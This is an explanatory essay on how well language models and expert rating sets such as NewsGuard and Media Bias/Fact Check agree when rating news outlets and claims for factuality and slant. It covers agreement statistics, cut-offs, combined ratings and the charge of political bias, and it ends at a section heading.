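# How reliable are language models as raters of factuality and slant?

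## What a rating of factuality or slant is, and how agreement is measured

The website Media Bias/Fact Check rates more than 9,000 outlets and organisations for bias and factual reporting, and fact-checking groups such as PolitiFact publish verdicts on single statements. Researchers use such ratings to estimate how much misinformation circulates on social media, and some browser extensions and news apps show them to readers. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce the same kinds of ratings far faster and more cheaply than people can. Researchers usually check a model's ratings by comparing them with those of human experts, but experts often disagree with one another. The significance of a match between model and expert therefore depends on what the expert was rating and how the researchers made the comparison.

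### Factuality and slant

A factuality rating is a judgement of how accurate a claim is, or how accurate an outlet's reporting usually is. Slant is a systematic lean towards one political side in what a text says, leaves out or emphasises. A text can have either fault without the other.

In *The Market for News*, the economists Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) show this with two made-up reports of one statistical release, in which US unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent. Neither report contains a false statement. The first, headlined "Recession Fears Grow", gives the new rate but not the old one, and quotes an economist who blames the administration. The second, headlined "Turnaround in Sight", describes an increase of just 0.2 percentage points without giving either rate, and quotes an optimistic bank strategist.

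A story can also be inaccurate without being slanted. Suppose a reporter misreads the table and writes, under a neutral headline, that unemployment fell from 6.3 to 6.1 percent, then quotes the economist and the strategist at equal length. A reader looking for slant would find nothing to object to.

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) compares how three outlets opened their stories about a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. Fox News reported that US forces had killed "at least 54" Iraqis and captured eight. The New York Times wrote "as many as 54" and added that Iraqis disputed the toll. Al Jazeera reported that commanders had no proof of the figure, and that the only bodies at the local hospital were those of civilians. Gentzkow and colleagues call this sort of selection and summary "filtering", and use "distortion" mainly for reports that misstate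 the facts. An outlet whose errors all favour one party is both inaccurate and slanted.

Bias, as they define it, is also relative. One outlet can be to the right of another, but in general there is no zero point that would make an outlet unbiased. That makes slant harder to rate than factuality. Anyone can check the unemployment story against the table, but to call an outlet centrist, a rater must first decide where the centre is, and a rater in another country may well decide differently.

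### Claims, outlets and editorial practice

Claim-level ratings judge one statement, and source-level ratings judge a whole outlet or website. Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, give a common reason for rating outlets: a new claim often comes with too little information to check, so the fact-checker relies on the reliability of its source instead. But a source's good record does not guarantee that any single statement is true. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives the example of an honest expert who misremembers on one occasion and makes a false statement, but is still credible. Likewise, a disreputable site may print a correct football score.

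Turning ratings of claims into a rating of their source requires decisions that have little to do with whether the claims are true. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a dataset of some 24,000 web domains, rests partly on fact-checks of single pages. Each page with misinformation lowers a site's score, and each credible page raises it. Science Feedback then divides the result by the site's monthly visitors, reasoning that popular sites attract more scrutiny. As a result, ten pages with misinformation lower a popular site's score less than a small site's.

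Many "credibility" scores also reward good editorial habits. The April 2026 version of NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine pass-or-fail criteria worth 100 points in total. A site earns 22 points for not publishing false content at a significant level, 12.5 for correcting errors and 7.5 for disclosing its ownership and financing. NewsGuard rates sites that score below 60 as "unreliable". A site that published nothing false could therefore score 50 and be rated "unreliable" if it never issued corrections, mixed news with opinion and failed all four transparency criteria.

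Media Bias/Fact Check also mixes slant into its ratings. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) describes and criticizes its formulas. Failed fact checks make up 40 percent of the "factual reporting" score, sourcing and transparency 25 percent each, and one-sidedness the last 10. A separate "credibility" level adds points for factual reporting, lack of bias, traffic and age, and subtracts some if the outlet's country restricts the press. A young outlet in a free country, with medium traffic and a "high" factual rating, gets 7 points and "high credibility" if it is rated least biased, but 5 points and "medium credibility" if it is rated left or right. Its reporting may be equally accurate in both cases. A model that rated only accuracy would then lose marks against this reference rating (the human rating that researchers score a model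 against, whether or not it is correct).

### Why competent raters disagree

Two competent raters can disagree because of noise, different cut-offs on the same scale, or different ideas of what they are rating.

Noise is variation with no reason behind it. For example, a fact-checker may rate a statement half true in March and mostly true in June on the same evidence. *Interrater reliability* (McHugh, 2012), a guide to agreement statistics for medical researchers, cites a study of how consistently the same person reads the same bone-density X-rays. The coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect consistency.

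A cut-off is the point on a scale at which a rater calls an item unreliable, false or slanted. NewsGuard's cut-off is 60. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) uses NewsGuard's scores but counts a site as low-credibility only if it scores 30 or less. A site with a score of 45 is therefore unreliable by NewsGuard's cut-off but not low-credibility by the paper's.

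Disagreements about what a rating means are the hardest to resolve. Media Bias/Fact Check's bias score gives 70 percent of its weight to the economic and social positions an outlet promotes and only 15 percent to the balance of its straight news, so a socialist newspaper with scrupulously even-handed news pages would be rated as left. A rater looking for slanting in Mullainathan and Shleifer's sense, the choice of favourable or unfavourable details, might find hardly any in those pages, and both raters would be applying their own definitions correctly.

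Adding raters reduces noise, and a common cut-off settles where to draw the line, but neither resolves a difference in definition. Averaging the two ratings of the socialist newspaper would give a rating of "mild left" that neither rater believes is correct.

A rating form can make raters appear to disagree when they don't. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that this can happen when a rater finds more than one answer reasonable but the form allows only one. For example, two fact-checkers who both think "true" and "misleading" are defensible verdicts on a claim might tick different boxes, and the data would then show a disagreement.

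### Percent agreement, kappa and rank correlation

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of models used as raters in medicine, focuses on three widely reported measures of agreement between models and people: the agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation. Tests on news also use these measures.

The agreement rate, or percent agreement, is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that some matches would occur even if the raters ignored the items completely. The statistician Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to allow for this:

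kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how much raters would agree by chance, given how often each uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters judge 100 claims and agree on 84 of them. If each calls 50 claims true, by chance they would both say "true" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of the claims and both say "false" on another 25 percent. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. If each calls 90 claims true, expected agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

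| | Each rater calls 50 true | Each rater calls 90 true |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "true" | 42 | 82 |
| Both say "false" | 42 | 2 |
| They disagree | 16 | 16 |
| Observed agreement | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.68 | 0.11 |

The drop comes from the row for "false". When each rater calls 90 claims true, 18 claims are called false by at least one rater, and only 2 of those by both. The 84 percent agreement is therefore misleading for someone who wants to catch false claims. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites a real dataset with the same kind of gap, where raw agreement is 0.80 and kappa is 0.59.

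Critics also object to kappa because its correction treats raters as if they were guessing. Trained raters mostly aren't, so kappa may understate their agreement. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated readings of laboratory samples with 94.2 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.555, and concedes that a laboratory director could not tell from the kappa alone whether there is a problem. McHugh advises calculating both percent agreement and kappa. The table also implies that kappas from two tests are hard to compare if one test contained many false claims and the other few.

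Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it can be used with any number of raters and when some ratings are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, so 1 again means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On an ordered scale, it can count a disagreement between "mostly true" and "true" as smaller than one between "false" and "true". Weighted versions of kappa do the same for two raters.

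Rank correlation, usually Spearman's rho, measures how similarly two raters order the items, from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. According to *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), researchers prefer correlations for checking models because the alternatives assume that all raters use the scale in the same way. However, two raters can order items identically and still disagree about which are unreliable. Suppose one rater gives five outlets 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 points, and a stricter one gives the same outlets 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30. Rho is 1, but if both call anything below 60 unreliable, the first rater calls one outlet unreliable and the stricter one calls three unreliable, and kappa for those verdicts is only 0.29. Rank correlation cannot detect a difference in cut-offs, because moving a cut-off changes which items fall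 below it but not their order.

### Reliability, validity and the human baseline

Agreement statistics measure reliability, which is whether the same rater or a different one would give the same rating again. They don't measure validity, which is whether the rating is right. McHugh quotes Cohen's remark that typically "there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments", but still interprets percent agreement as the percentage of the data that are correct. That does not follow, because two raters can make the same mistake.

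The difference matters more now that language models do so much of the rating. A model judge is a language model instructed to score outlets, claims or, most often, other models' answers. Developers use model judges to score benchmarks, and researchers use them to label large collections of text. Guerdan and colleagues describe two further uses. In content filtering, the judge decides which of a system's outputs to allow. In prevalence estimation, it estimates what share of the outputs has some property, such as toxic language. Both uses require a cut-off to turn a score into a yes or no, so a high rank correlation is not enough to show that a judge is fit for either.

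Model judges can be reliable without being valid. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports an example in which GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro judged model-written legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the three models but only 0.09 among the three human annotators. Each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. The models evidently shared a standard that differed from the annotators'. It is harder to say whether the models' standard was worse, because the annotators agreed too little with one another for their average score to be a good benchmark.

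Agreement between a model and experts means little without a human baseline, which is how well the experts agree with each other on the same items. A kappa of 0.6 between model and expert is poor if the experts reach 0.9 among themselves, but respectable if they also reach 0.6.

Model-human agreement and human-human agreement have to be measured the same way to be compared fairly. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 for a GPT-5.4-mini judge and kappas of 0.82 to 0.91 for pairs of human experts, which puts the model at the bottom of the human range. But this comparison slightly favors the model. Its kappa measures agreement with the combined labels of five experts, which should be less noisy than one person's labels, while the human kappas measure agreement between two individuals.

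Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that avoids this problem. It needs at least three human annotators and about 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks whether the model or that person comes closer to the other annotators' verdicts on each item. A tie counts as a win for both. For example, if the annotator set aside calls a claim true and the other three call it false, a model that answers "false" wins that item. The researcher repeats this for every annotator and tests whether the model's share of wins is significantly larger than the person's share minus a small allowance. If the model passes against at least half of the annotators, Calderon and colleagues consider it justified to use the model in place of a human.

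The allowance is made because models cost less than people, and it lets a model pass even if it is slightly worse than the annotators. A model can also pass by sharing the annotators' mistakes, since the procedure measures closeness to the other annotators and doesn't separately check who is right.

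## Six expert rating sets compared across 11,520 news sites

The human baseline for rating news outlets comes from comparing one rating set with another. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, which together cover 11,520 web domains, and found that they mostly rank sites in a similar order. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation in tweets, justifies its use of NewsGuard partly by citing the consistency of NewsGuard's ratings with other sets.

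### What the six sets measure

| Rating set | Sites | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 | Credibility and transparency, on nine criteria |
| Lasser and colleagues | 4,767 | Accuracy, reliability and transparency, coded from existing lists of problematic sites |
| Media Bias/Fact Check | 3,216 | Factual reporting and bias |
| Iffy Index | 1,388 | Unreliable sites only |
| Ad Fontes Media | 283 | Reliability and bias of articles, each read by at least three analysts (left, right and centre) |
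| Eight professional fact-checkers | 60 | How much they trust each site |

The six sets are not fully independent, because the Iffy Index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low in credibility. Since the index lists only bad sites, Lin and colleagues gave every listed site a 0 and every other site in the study a 1. For example, whatdoesitmean.com gets a perfect 1 because it isn't on the list, but it scores 0.11 or lower in the three other sets with a published rating for it.

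The sets also share fewer sites than their sizes suggest. NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check share 1,691 sites, about half of Media Bias/Fact Check's total and a fifth of NewsGuard's. NewsGuard shares 264 sites with Ad Fontes Media and only 44 with the fact-checkers. Any correlation between two sets covers only the sites that both teams chose to rate, which are probably better known than average.

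### High correlations and different cut-offs

Lin and colleagues rescaled each set to run from 0 (lowest quality) to 1 (highest) and compared the sets in pairs. Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Spearman's rank correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. So there is no single human baseline for rating outlets. A model that correlates at 0.6 with one set might agree with it more than some of the other expert sets do and much less than others.

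A correlation doesn't show where raters set their cutoff for low quality. NewsGuard's cutoff is 0.60 on the rescaled range. If a researcher applied it to every set, 80 percent of the fact-checkers' sites would count as low quality, but only 29 percent of Ad Fontes Media's.

Much of that gap comes from which sites are in each set. The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who recruited the fact-checkers, chose 20 mainstream outlets, 22 hyperpartisan sites and 18 producers of fake news. But 80 percent of the 60 sites, or 48, scored below 0.60, so at least eight of those were mainstream outlets. The fact-checkers also tended to give lower scores than other raters. They gave the Chicago Tribune 0.58, while NewsGuard gave it 0.92 and Ad Fontes Media gave it 0.90.

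Two nearly identical ratings can fall on opposite sides of a reliability cut-off. Fox News gets 0.57 from NewsGuard and 0.61 from Ad Fontes Media, so it counts as unreliable under the first rating but not under the second.

Researchers use different cut-offs for reliability, even with the same ratings and the same platform. *MurkySky* (2025), which tracks unreliable news on the social network Bluesky, uses NewsGuard's own cut-off. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* uses 30 instead and calls sites mainstream only above 60, so sites in between belong to neither group. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses the combined ratings that Lin and colleagues published to sort outlets into three groups of nearly equal size, so about a third of the outlets will always be "low quality", however good they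 are.

Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, examined NewsGuard's database over time and across countries. They warn that labelling sites only as "trustworthy" or "untrustworthy" can compromise the validity of the results. According to online reading notes on the paper, the measured share of untrustworthy news for the German party AfD roughly doubled with the 2024 version of the ratings, almost entirely because the newspaper site bild.de had crossed the cut-off between the two labels.

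### Easy sites and contested ones

Lin and colleagues published the ratings of a few sites as examples. These ten come from their table of original ratings, before they filled any gaps:

| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Lasser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Washington Post | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Huffington Post | 0.83 | – | 0.52 | 0.50 |
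| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Raw Story | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| What Does It Mean | 0.11 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rating sets agree about the highest- and lowest-rated sites. They also agree about Reuters and Infowars, which appear in a second table that includes filled-in ratings. Reuters gets at least 0.96 in every column except the fact-checkers' (0.67, which may be a filled-in value), and Infowars gets at most 0.16 in any column.

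The raters agree less about sites in the middle. Common Dreams, a left-wing US site, gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. A difference in strictness or scale can't fully explain this gap, because Media Bias/Fact Check ranks Common Dreams above Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax, while the fact-checkers rank it below all three.

Sites at the extremes raise the correlation between raters because correlation depends on how large the raters' disagreements are compared with the spread of the sites. Adding sites that everyone rates very high or very low increases the spread without changing the disagreements about the other sites. For the six sites from Huffington Post to Newsmax, the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check and the fact-checkers have a Pearson correlation of 0.33. Adding the two newspapers above them and the two sites below them doubles the correlation to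 0.66.

Ten example sites are too few to estimate the real correlation, but the full data have the same feature, since well over half of the fact-checkers' 60 sites were either mainstream outlets or producers of fake news. Someone who wants to keep Infowars out of a news feed can trust a high correlation, but it is much less useful for deciding whether Common Dreams is more reliable than Fox News.

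### How the combined rating works

Lin and colleagues also wanted a single score for every site, so they used software to fill in the missing ratings. The fact-checkers had rated 60 of the 11,520 sites, so the software supplied more than 99 percent of the scores in their set. The software estimated how one set's scores relate to another's from sites with several ratings, then predicted the missing scores without changing the real ones.

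The researchers ran this procedure with various settings and kept the version in which the sets had the highest average correlation with one another. That choice favours agreement, so the filled-in data can't be used as further evidence that experts agree. The correlations of 0.32 to 0.86 come from the original ratings, so they aren't affected. The method did recover missing values relatively well when the researchers tested it with simulated gaps.

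They then combined the columns using principal component analysis. Each site now had 16 numbers, because three of the sets rate more than one quality and the researchers had added averages and minimums of those ratings. The analysis finds the weighted sum of the 16 numbers that keeps as much as possible of the differences between sites, called the first principal component. The researchers rescaled this sum to run from 0 to 1 to get the combined rating, which is 1.00 for Reuters, 0.86 for the New York Times, 0.59 for MSNBC, 0.41 for Daily Kos and 0.00 for Natural News.

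The first component, a combined rating of each site, explains 68 percent of the variance in the 16 columns. The other 32 percent consists of differences that no single ranking can express. If all the columns had the same variance and every pair had the same correlation r, the first component would explain (1 + 15r) / 16 of the variance, and 68 percent would correspond to an r of about 0.66.

Some of that 68 percent comes from how the measure was constructed. Thirteen of the 16 columns come from three sets (Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media, and Lasser and colleagues), and an average will correlate with the numbers that went into it regardless of whether the raters agree. The columns also include Media Bias/Fact Check's and Ad Fontes Media's ratings of how unbiased a site is, so the combined rating mixes factuality with slant, and an accurate but partisan outlet can be rated lower for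 its partisanship. The published version leaves out NewsGuard, which doesn't allow others to publish aggregates of its ratings, but Lin and colleagues report very similar results with NewsGuard included.

My main worry would be different for someone using the score as a reference rating, as researchers have since done with language models.

A single combined score doesn't show how much the raters disagreed. Common Dreams gets 0.54 and Fox News 0.53. Five of the six original ratings for Fox lie between 0.48 and 0.61, so 0.53 is a fair summary. The score for Common Dreams is a compromise between very different ratings, and a model that answered either 0.75 or 0.03 would agree with an expert.

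### Why earlier studies found less agreement

Earlier comparisons found less agreement. *Higher Ground* (Bozarth, Saraf and Budak, 2020) compared five lists of "fake news" sites that researchers had used to study the 2016 US election. About half of the sites were on only one list, and 5.7 percent were on all five. The overlap between two lists, measured as the number of sites on both divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.08, for Media Bias/Fact Check and the news site Daily Dot, to 0.48. The 0.48 overstates independent agreement because it comes from comparing PolitiFact's list with a compilation that includes that list.

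Lin and colleagues reasonably object that overlap is a poor measure of agreement. A site may be missing from a list because the compilers cleared it or because they never looked at it. Bozarth and colleagues themselves found that popular sites were generally more likely to be listed.

The differences between lists still matter for measuring misinformation, though. In about a million tweets that linked to news sites, the share of links to fake news ranged from roughly 2 to 40 percent, depending on the list. Most of the difference came from sites of "mixed" factuality, where the ratings in the table above also disagree. Trends were more consistent, and Bozarth and colleagues found that fake news rose during the general election campaign whichever combination of lists they used.

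Sometimes the choice of rater makes little difference. In *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024) studied about 14 billion pages of Bing search results and found that about 82 percent of visits to unreliable sites came from people who had searched for such a site by name. Their conclusions held when they replaced NewsGuard's ratings with those of Media Bias/Fact Check.

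Lin and colleagues also cite *News Source Credibility in the Eyes of Different Assessors* (Mensio and Alani, 2019) as finding lower agreement. They attribute this to the inclusion of less credible and non-expert raters, such as Web of Trust, which collects ratings from the public. Web of Trust did rate the site Zero Hedge 90 percent trustworthy, while NewsGuard gave it an entirely negative score. But Mensio and Alani also found very high agreement overall among NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Web of Trust, so the public's ratings can't explain all of the difference. One of the starkest disagreements in their data, between two other raters, was based on a single site that both had rated.

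### Evidence from Italy and the rest of Europe

Most of these ratings are of American sites. *A Structured Analysis of Journalistic Evaluations for News Source Reliability* (Pratelli and Petrocchi, 2022) compared NewsGuard's ratings of 31 Italian outlets with those of the Global Disinformation Index, an organisation that scores sites for their risk of carrying disinformation. The comparison used each organisation's own threshold, 60 for NewsGuard and 50 for the Index.

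| | Index: reliable | Index: unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard: reliable | 20 | 7 |
| NewsGuard: unreliable | 0 | 4 |

NewsGuard and the Index agree on 24 of 31 outlets, or 77.4 percent. Chance would account for much of that agreement because both approve of most outlets, and kappa is only 0.42. In all seven disagreements, NewsGuard approves of the outlet and the Index does not. Noise would probably have produced some disagreements in the other direction, so it seems more likely that the Index is stricter.

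Pratelli and Petrocchi then matched the two organisations' criteria and compared the verdicts on each. Agreement was 97 percent on bias in articles and on sensational language, and 94 percent on the accuracy of headlines. It was only 23 percent on procedures for checking facts and correcting errors, and 19 percent on funding. This is surprising, because whether a site discloses its funding should be easier to establish than whether its articles are biased. Pratelli and Petrocchi, who had assessed the outlets for the Index themselves, suggest that the disagreement arose because the annotators had different instructions and backgrounds. Some of the matched criteria also overlap only in part. The high figures may overstate how similarly the two organisations judge outlets, since two raters will agree on nearly every outlet if nearly every outlet passes.

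Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* span more than 100 countries and draw on many more European raters, including Italian and Slovak blacklists, a Czech rating of 1,244 sites and a survey of local media experts. A list qualifies if it meets three of five criteria, such as a transparent method or a commitment to non-partisanship. Science Feedback converts each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, takes a plain average for each site, and recommends sorting the results into five bands from "least reliable" to "most reliable".

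The conversion involves a good deal of judgement. The French weekly Courrier International describes its sources in words, which an analyst turned into numbers. The German tabloid Bild, for example, got 0.5 after a remark that its circulation was more impressive than its quality. Other entries have little to do with news. Science Feedback gives a 1 to all 6,246 domains on a ranking of research centres, so the dataset adds less on news outlets than the number of sites covered suggests.

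The average also counts some raters more than once, because Science Feedback includes Lin and colleagues' combined rating, which already covers Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, and then adds those two separately. Science Feedback has considered giving less weight to raters who are often far from the consensus. That would reduce the influence of careless raters, but also of a careful rater who noticed something the others missed.

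### Does agreement show that the differences are real?

Lin and colleagues infer from the correlations that the differences in quality "may be veridical", meaning that some sites really have higher standards than others. They concede that any bias shared by all the sets would carry over into the combined rating.

Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues reply that the sets agree because all of them reproduce the same conventional opinions about which media are respectable and where the political centre lies. They also dispute how researchers describe Media Bias/Fact Check. Lin and colleagues call it a website maintained by a team of researchers and journalists, but according to its own "About" page, one man, Dave Van Zandt, owns and operates it and makes all final editorial decisions. The site adopted a much more detailed scoring system in 2025, so correlations from 2022 data may not apply to its current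 ratings. By contrast, *MEDIAREF* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the critique, treats the site's outlet profiles as "gold-standard".

Part of this critique is weak. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues argue that the rating organisations seek neutrality by sampling average people, but NewsGuard uses trained journalists who apply nine criteria. Still, raters could agree simply because they know the same reputations. *Friends as Sensors* notes earlier findings that even lay people's trust in news sources tracks the assessments of professional fact-checkers. That may be because quality is easy to see, or because both groups have heard the same things about the New York Times and Infowars.

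The raters also share evidence. Both Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard mark sites down for stories that fact-checkers have found to be false, so one published fact-check can lower a site's score in both sets. That agreement is justified if the fact-check is right, but the correlation between the sets rises even if it is wrong and both raters repeat its mistake.

This makes it hard to validate the ratings against fact-checks. Mensio and Alani compared NewsGuard's ratings with verdicts from eight fact-checking organisations and found that, on the whole, the ratings never contradicted the verdicts on stories from the same sites. That is encouraging, but fact-checkers pick suspicious stories, and NewsGuard may have used some of the same verdicts. A cleaner test would draw stories at random from each site, remove the outlet's name and have people check them from scratch. Reuters would almost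 certainly score higher than Infowars. The result for Common Dreams would be more informative, because it could show whether the 0.75 or the 0.03 was closer to the truth.

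## NewsGuard and the charge of political bias

Raters can agree with one another and still share a political bias. Conservative critics in the United States accuse NewsGuard, whose scores many researchers use as reference ratings, of such a bias. The accusation also matters for language models because AI companies can license the same scores to train them.

### How NewsGuard scores a site

The journalists Steven Brill and Gordon Crovitz founded NewsGuard in 2018. By February 2026 its staff had rated 38,742 news sources, including 12,765 websites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

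Five of the nine criteria concern credibility and carry 75 of the 100 points: avoiding false content (22), gathering and presenting information responsibly (18), correcting errors (12.5), separating news from opinion (12.5) and avoiding deceptive headlines (10). A site earns the other 25 points for transparency, by disclosing its ownership and financing, labelling advertisements, revealing who is in charge and naming its writers. Because each criterion is pass or fail, a site that narrowly fails one loses as many points as a site that fails it badly.

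A NewsGuard analyst judges the site and writes a "Nutrition Label", a report with examples of the site's failures. Senior staff then review and fact-check the label and the score. Before publishing, NewsGuard asks for a reply from any publisher that appears to fail a criterion. NewsGuard counts more than 2,000 websites that have improved their practices after such exchanges. The score therefore depends partly on whether a publisher cooperates. A site can gain 7.5 points by adding a page about its owners and funding, but a publisher who sees NewsGuard as a political opponent may choose not to add one.

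NewsGuard requires analysts to sign a pledge of nonpartisanship and has several people edit each rating to guard against bias, according to its *News Reliability Ratings*. Ad Fontes Media has analysts from the left, right and centre read each article. A pledge may discourage deliberate favouritism, but it can't reveal a bias that all the editors share.

NewsGuard sells its ratings to readers, through a browser extension, and to advertisers. The average automated advertising campaign runs on 44,000 websites, far more than an advertiser could check by hand, so some advertisers and their agencies use ratings to decide which sites to avoid.

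NewsGuard also markets its data to AI companies. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, traces this business to February 2023, when NewsGuard announced a machine-readable version of its data. NewsGuard encouraged AI companies to use the data in supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Microsoft has licensed the data for its search engine, Bing, and in 2026 NewsGuard launched a chatbot that uses the ratings. A model trained on NewsGuard's scores could reproduce them without being able to judge a site itself, which complicates any test that compares models' ratings with NewsGuard's.

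### The evidence for bias

The best-known evidence for the charge comes from *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets* (Vazquez, 2023), which found that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. Vazquez works for the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it regards as falsehoods and censorship in the media. No single criterion could produce the whole gap, because the heaviest is worth only 22 points.

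The Media Research Center has also accused NewsGuard of applying its criteria unevenly. In 2022 USA Today removed more than 20 articles after finding that a reporter had fabricated sources. NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves USA Today's Perfect Score Unchanged* (2022) objects that the newspaper kept its score of 100 even though NewsGuard acknowledged the scandal. This is better evidence than a gap in averages, because it concerns how NewsGuard treated a known fault. But removing the articles is the sort of correction that NewsGuard's criteria reward, and one reporter's fabrications may not amount to a "significant level" of false content. To show bias, the critics would need to find a right-leaning outlet that lost points after handling a similar scandal equally well.

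In the most striking comparison, Sibarium points out that NewsGuard gives China Daily, an English-language newspaper run by the Chinese state, more than twice the score of Newsmax, a conservative American broadcaster and website. Sibarium also recalls that Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about a laptop belonging to Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son, was a "hoax", but the laptop turned out to be genuine.

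Pass-or-fail scoring can produce such a result without any political favouritism. A state newspaper that publishes falsehoods, ignores opposing views and mixes news with opinion would lose 52.5 points. If it named the government as its owner and passed every other criterion, it would score 47.5. A partisan website that failed the same three criteria, and also failed on corrections, headlines and ownership, would score 17.5. The newspaper's score would be more than twice the website's, although NewsGuard would call both unreliable.

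The scores add up points for different practices, so reading them as "more than twice as reliable" is misleading. But the criticism has some merit. An 18-point deduction for irresponsible presentation seems mild for a newspaper that can't report freely on its own government, and a chatbot that ranked sources by score would rank the newspaper above the website.

NewsGuard answers the general charge of bias with examples. Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the Washington Examiner higher than the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller higher than Daily Kos. These three chosen pairs show that right-leaning outlets can outscore left-leaning ones, but right-leaning outlets could still score much lower on average. NewsGuard also points out that, within a few months, one advocacy group accused it of bias against conservatives and another accused it of bias towards them. That doesn't prove much either,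 since one of the groups could be right.

### What a gap in averages can prove

The argument from average scores to bias runs as follows:

1. Left-leaning outlets score higher on average than right-leaning outlets.
2. Both groups follow the practices that NewsGuard measures equally well.
3. So NewsGuard must be marking right-leaning outlets down for things that it accepts from left-leaning ones.

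The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the 25-point gap is evidence only for premise 1. The gap will seem damning to someone who already believes premise 2 but unremarkable to someone who thinks right-leaning outlets have lower standards.

Scores alone can't show whether a rater is politically biased. Suppose a rater scores ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning outlets, none of which publishes anything false. An outlet that corrects its errors and separates news from opinion gets 100 points, and an outlet that does neither gets 75. The table shows two cases, one with a fair rater and one with a biased rater who wrongly fails six right-leaning outlets.

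| | Fair rater | Biased rater |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning outlets that meet both standards | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Left-leaning outlets that the rater passes | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right-leaning outlets that meet both standards | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right-leaning outlets that the rater passes | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average score, left-leaning | 95 | 95 |
| Average score, right-leaning | 80 | 80 |

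The published scores are identical in both cases, with a 15-point gap. The only way to tell the raters apart is to check whether the outlets correct their errors and separate news from opinion.

The fair rater may still be open to criticism. All twenty outlets are equally accurate, so a rating of accuracy alone would show no gap. The 15-point gap comes entirely from the decision to reward two editorial habits that are more common on the left in this example. Whether that decision is a form of bias depends on what the habits do for readers. If outlets that don't correct their errors mislead readers more in the long run, the lower score is a useful warning. If they don't, the criterion penalises a style of publishing that happens to be more common on one side of politics.

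It would help to know which criteria produce the gap. Spotlight PA's *Pennsylvania news integrity report* breaks down NewsGuard's verdicts on that state's outlets by criterion. More than 99 percent pass the one on false content, but only 70 percent pass the one on gathering and presenting information responsibly. Others can check an accusation of falsehood, but whether a site presents information responsibly is more a matter of judgement, so a rater's politics could more easily affect the answer. The Pennsylvania figures don't separate left-leaning outlets from right-leaning ones. A national breakdown that did would be more informative than any average score.

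### The Complexity Science Hub study

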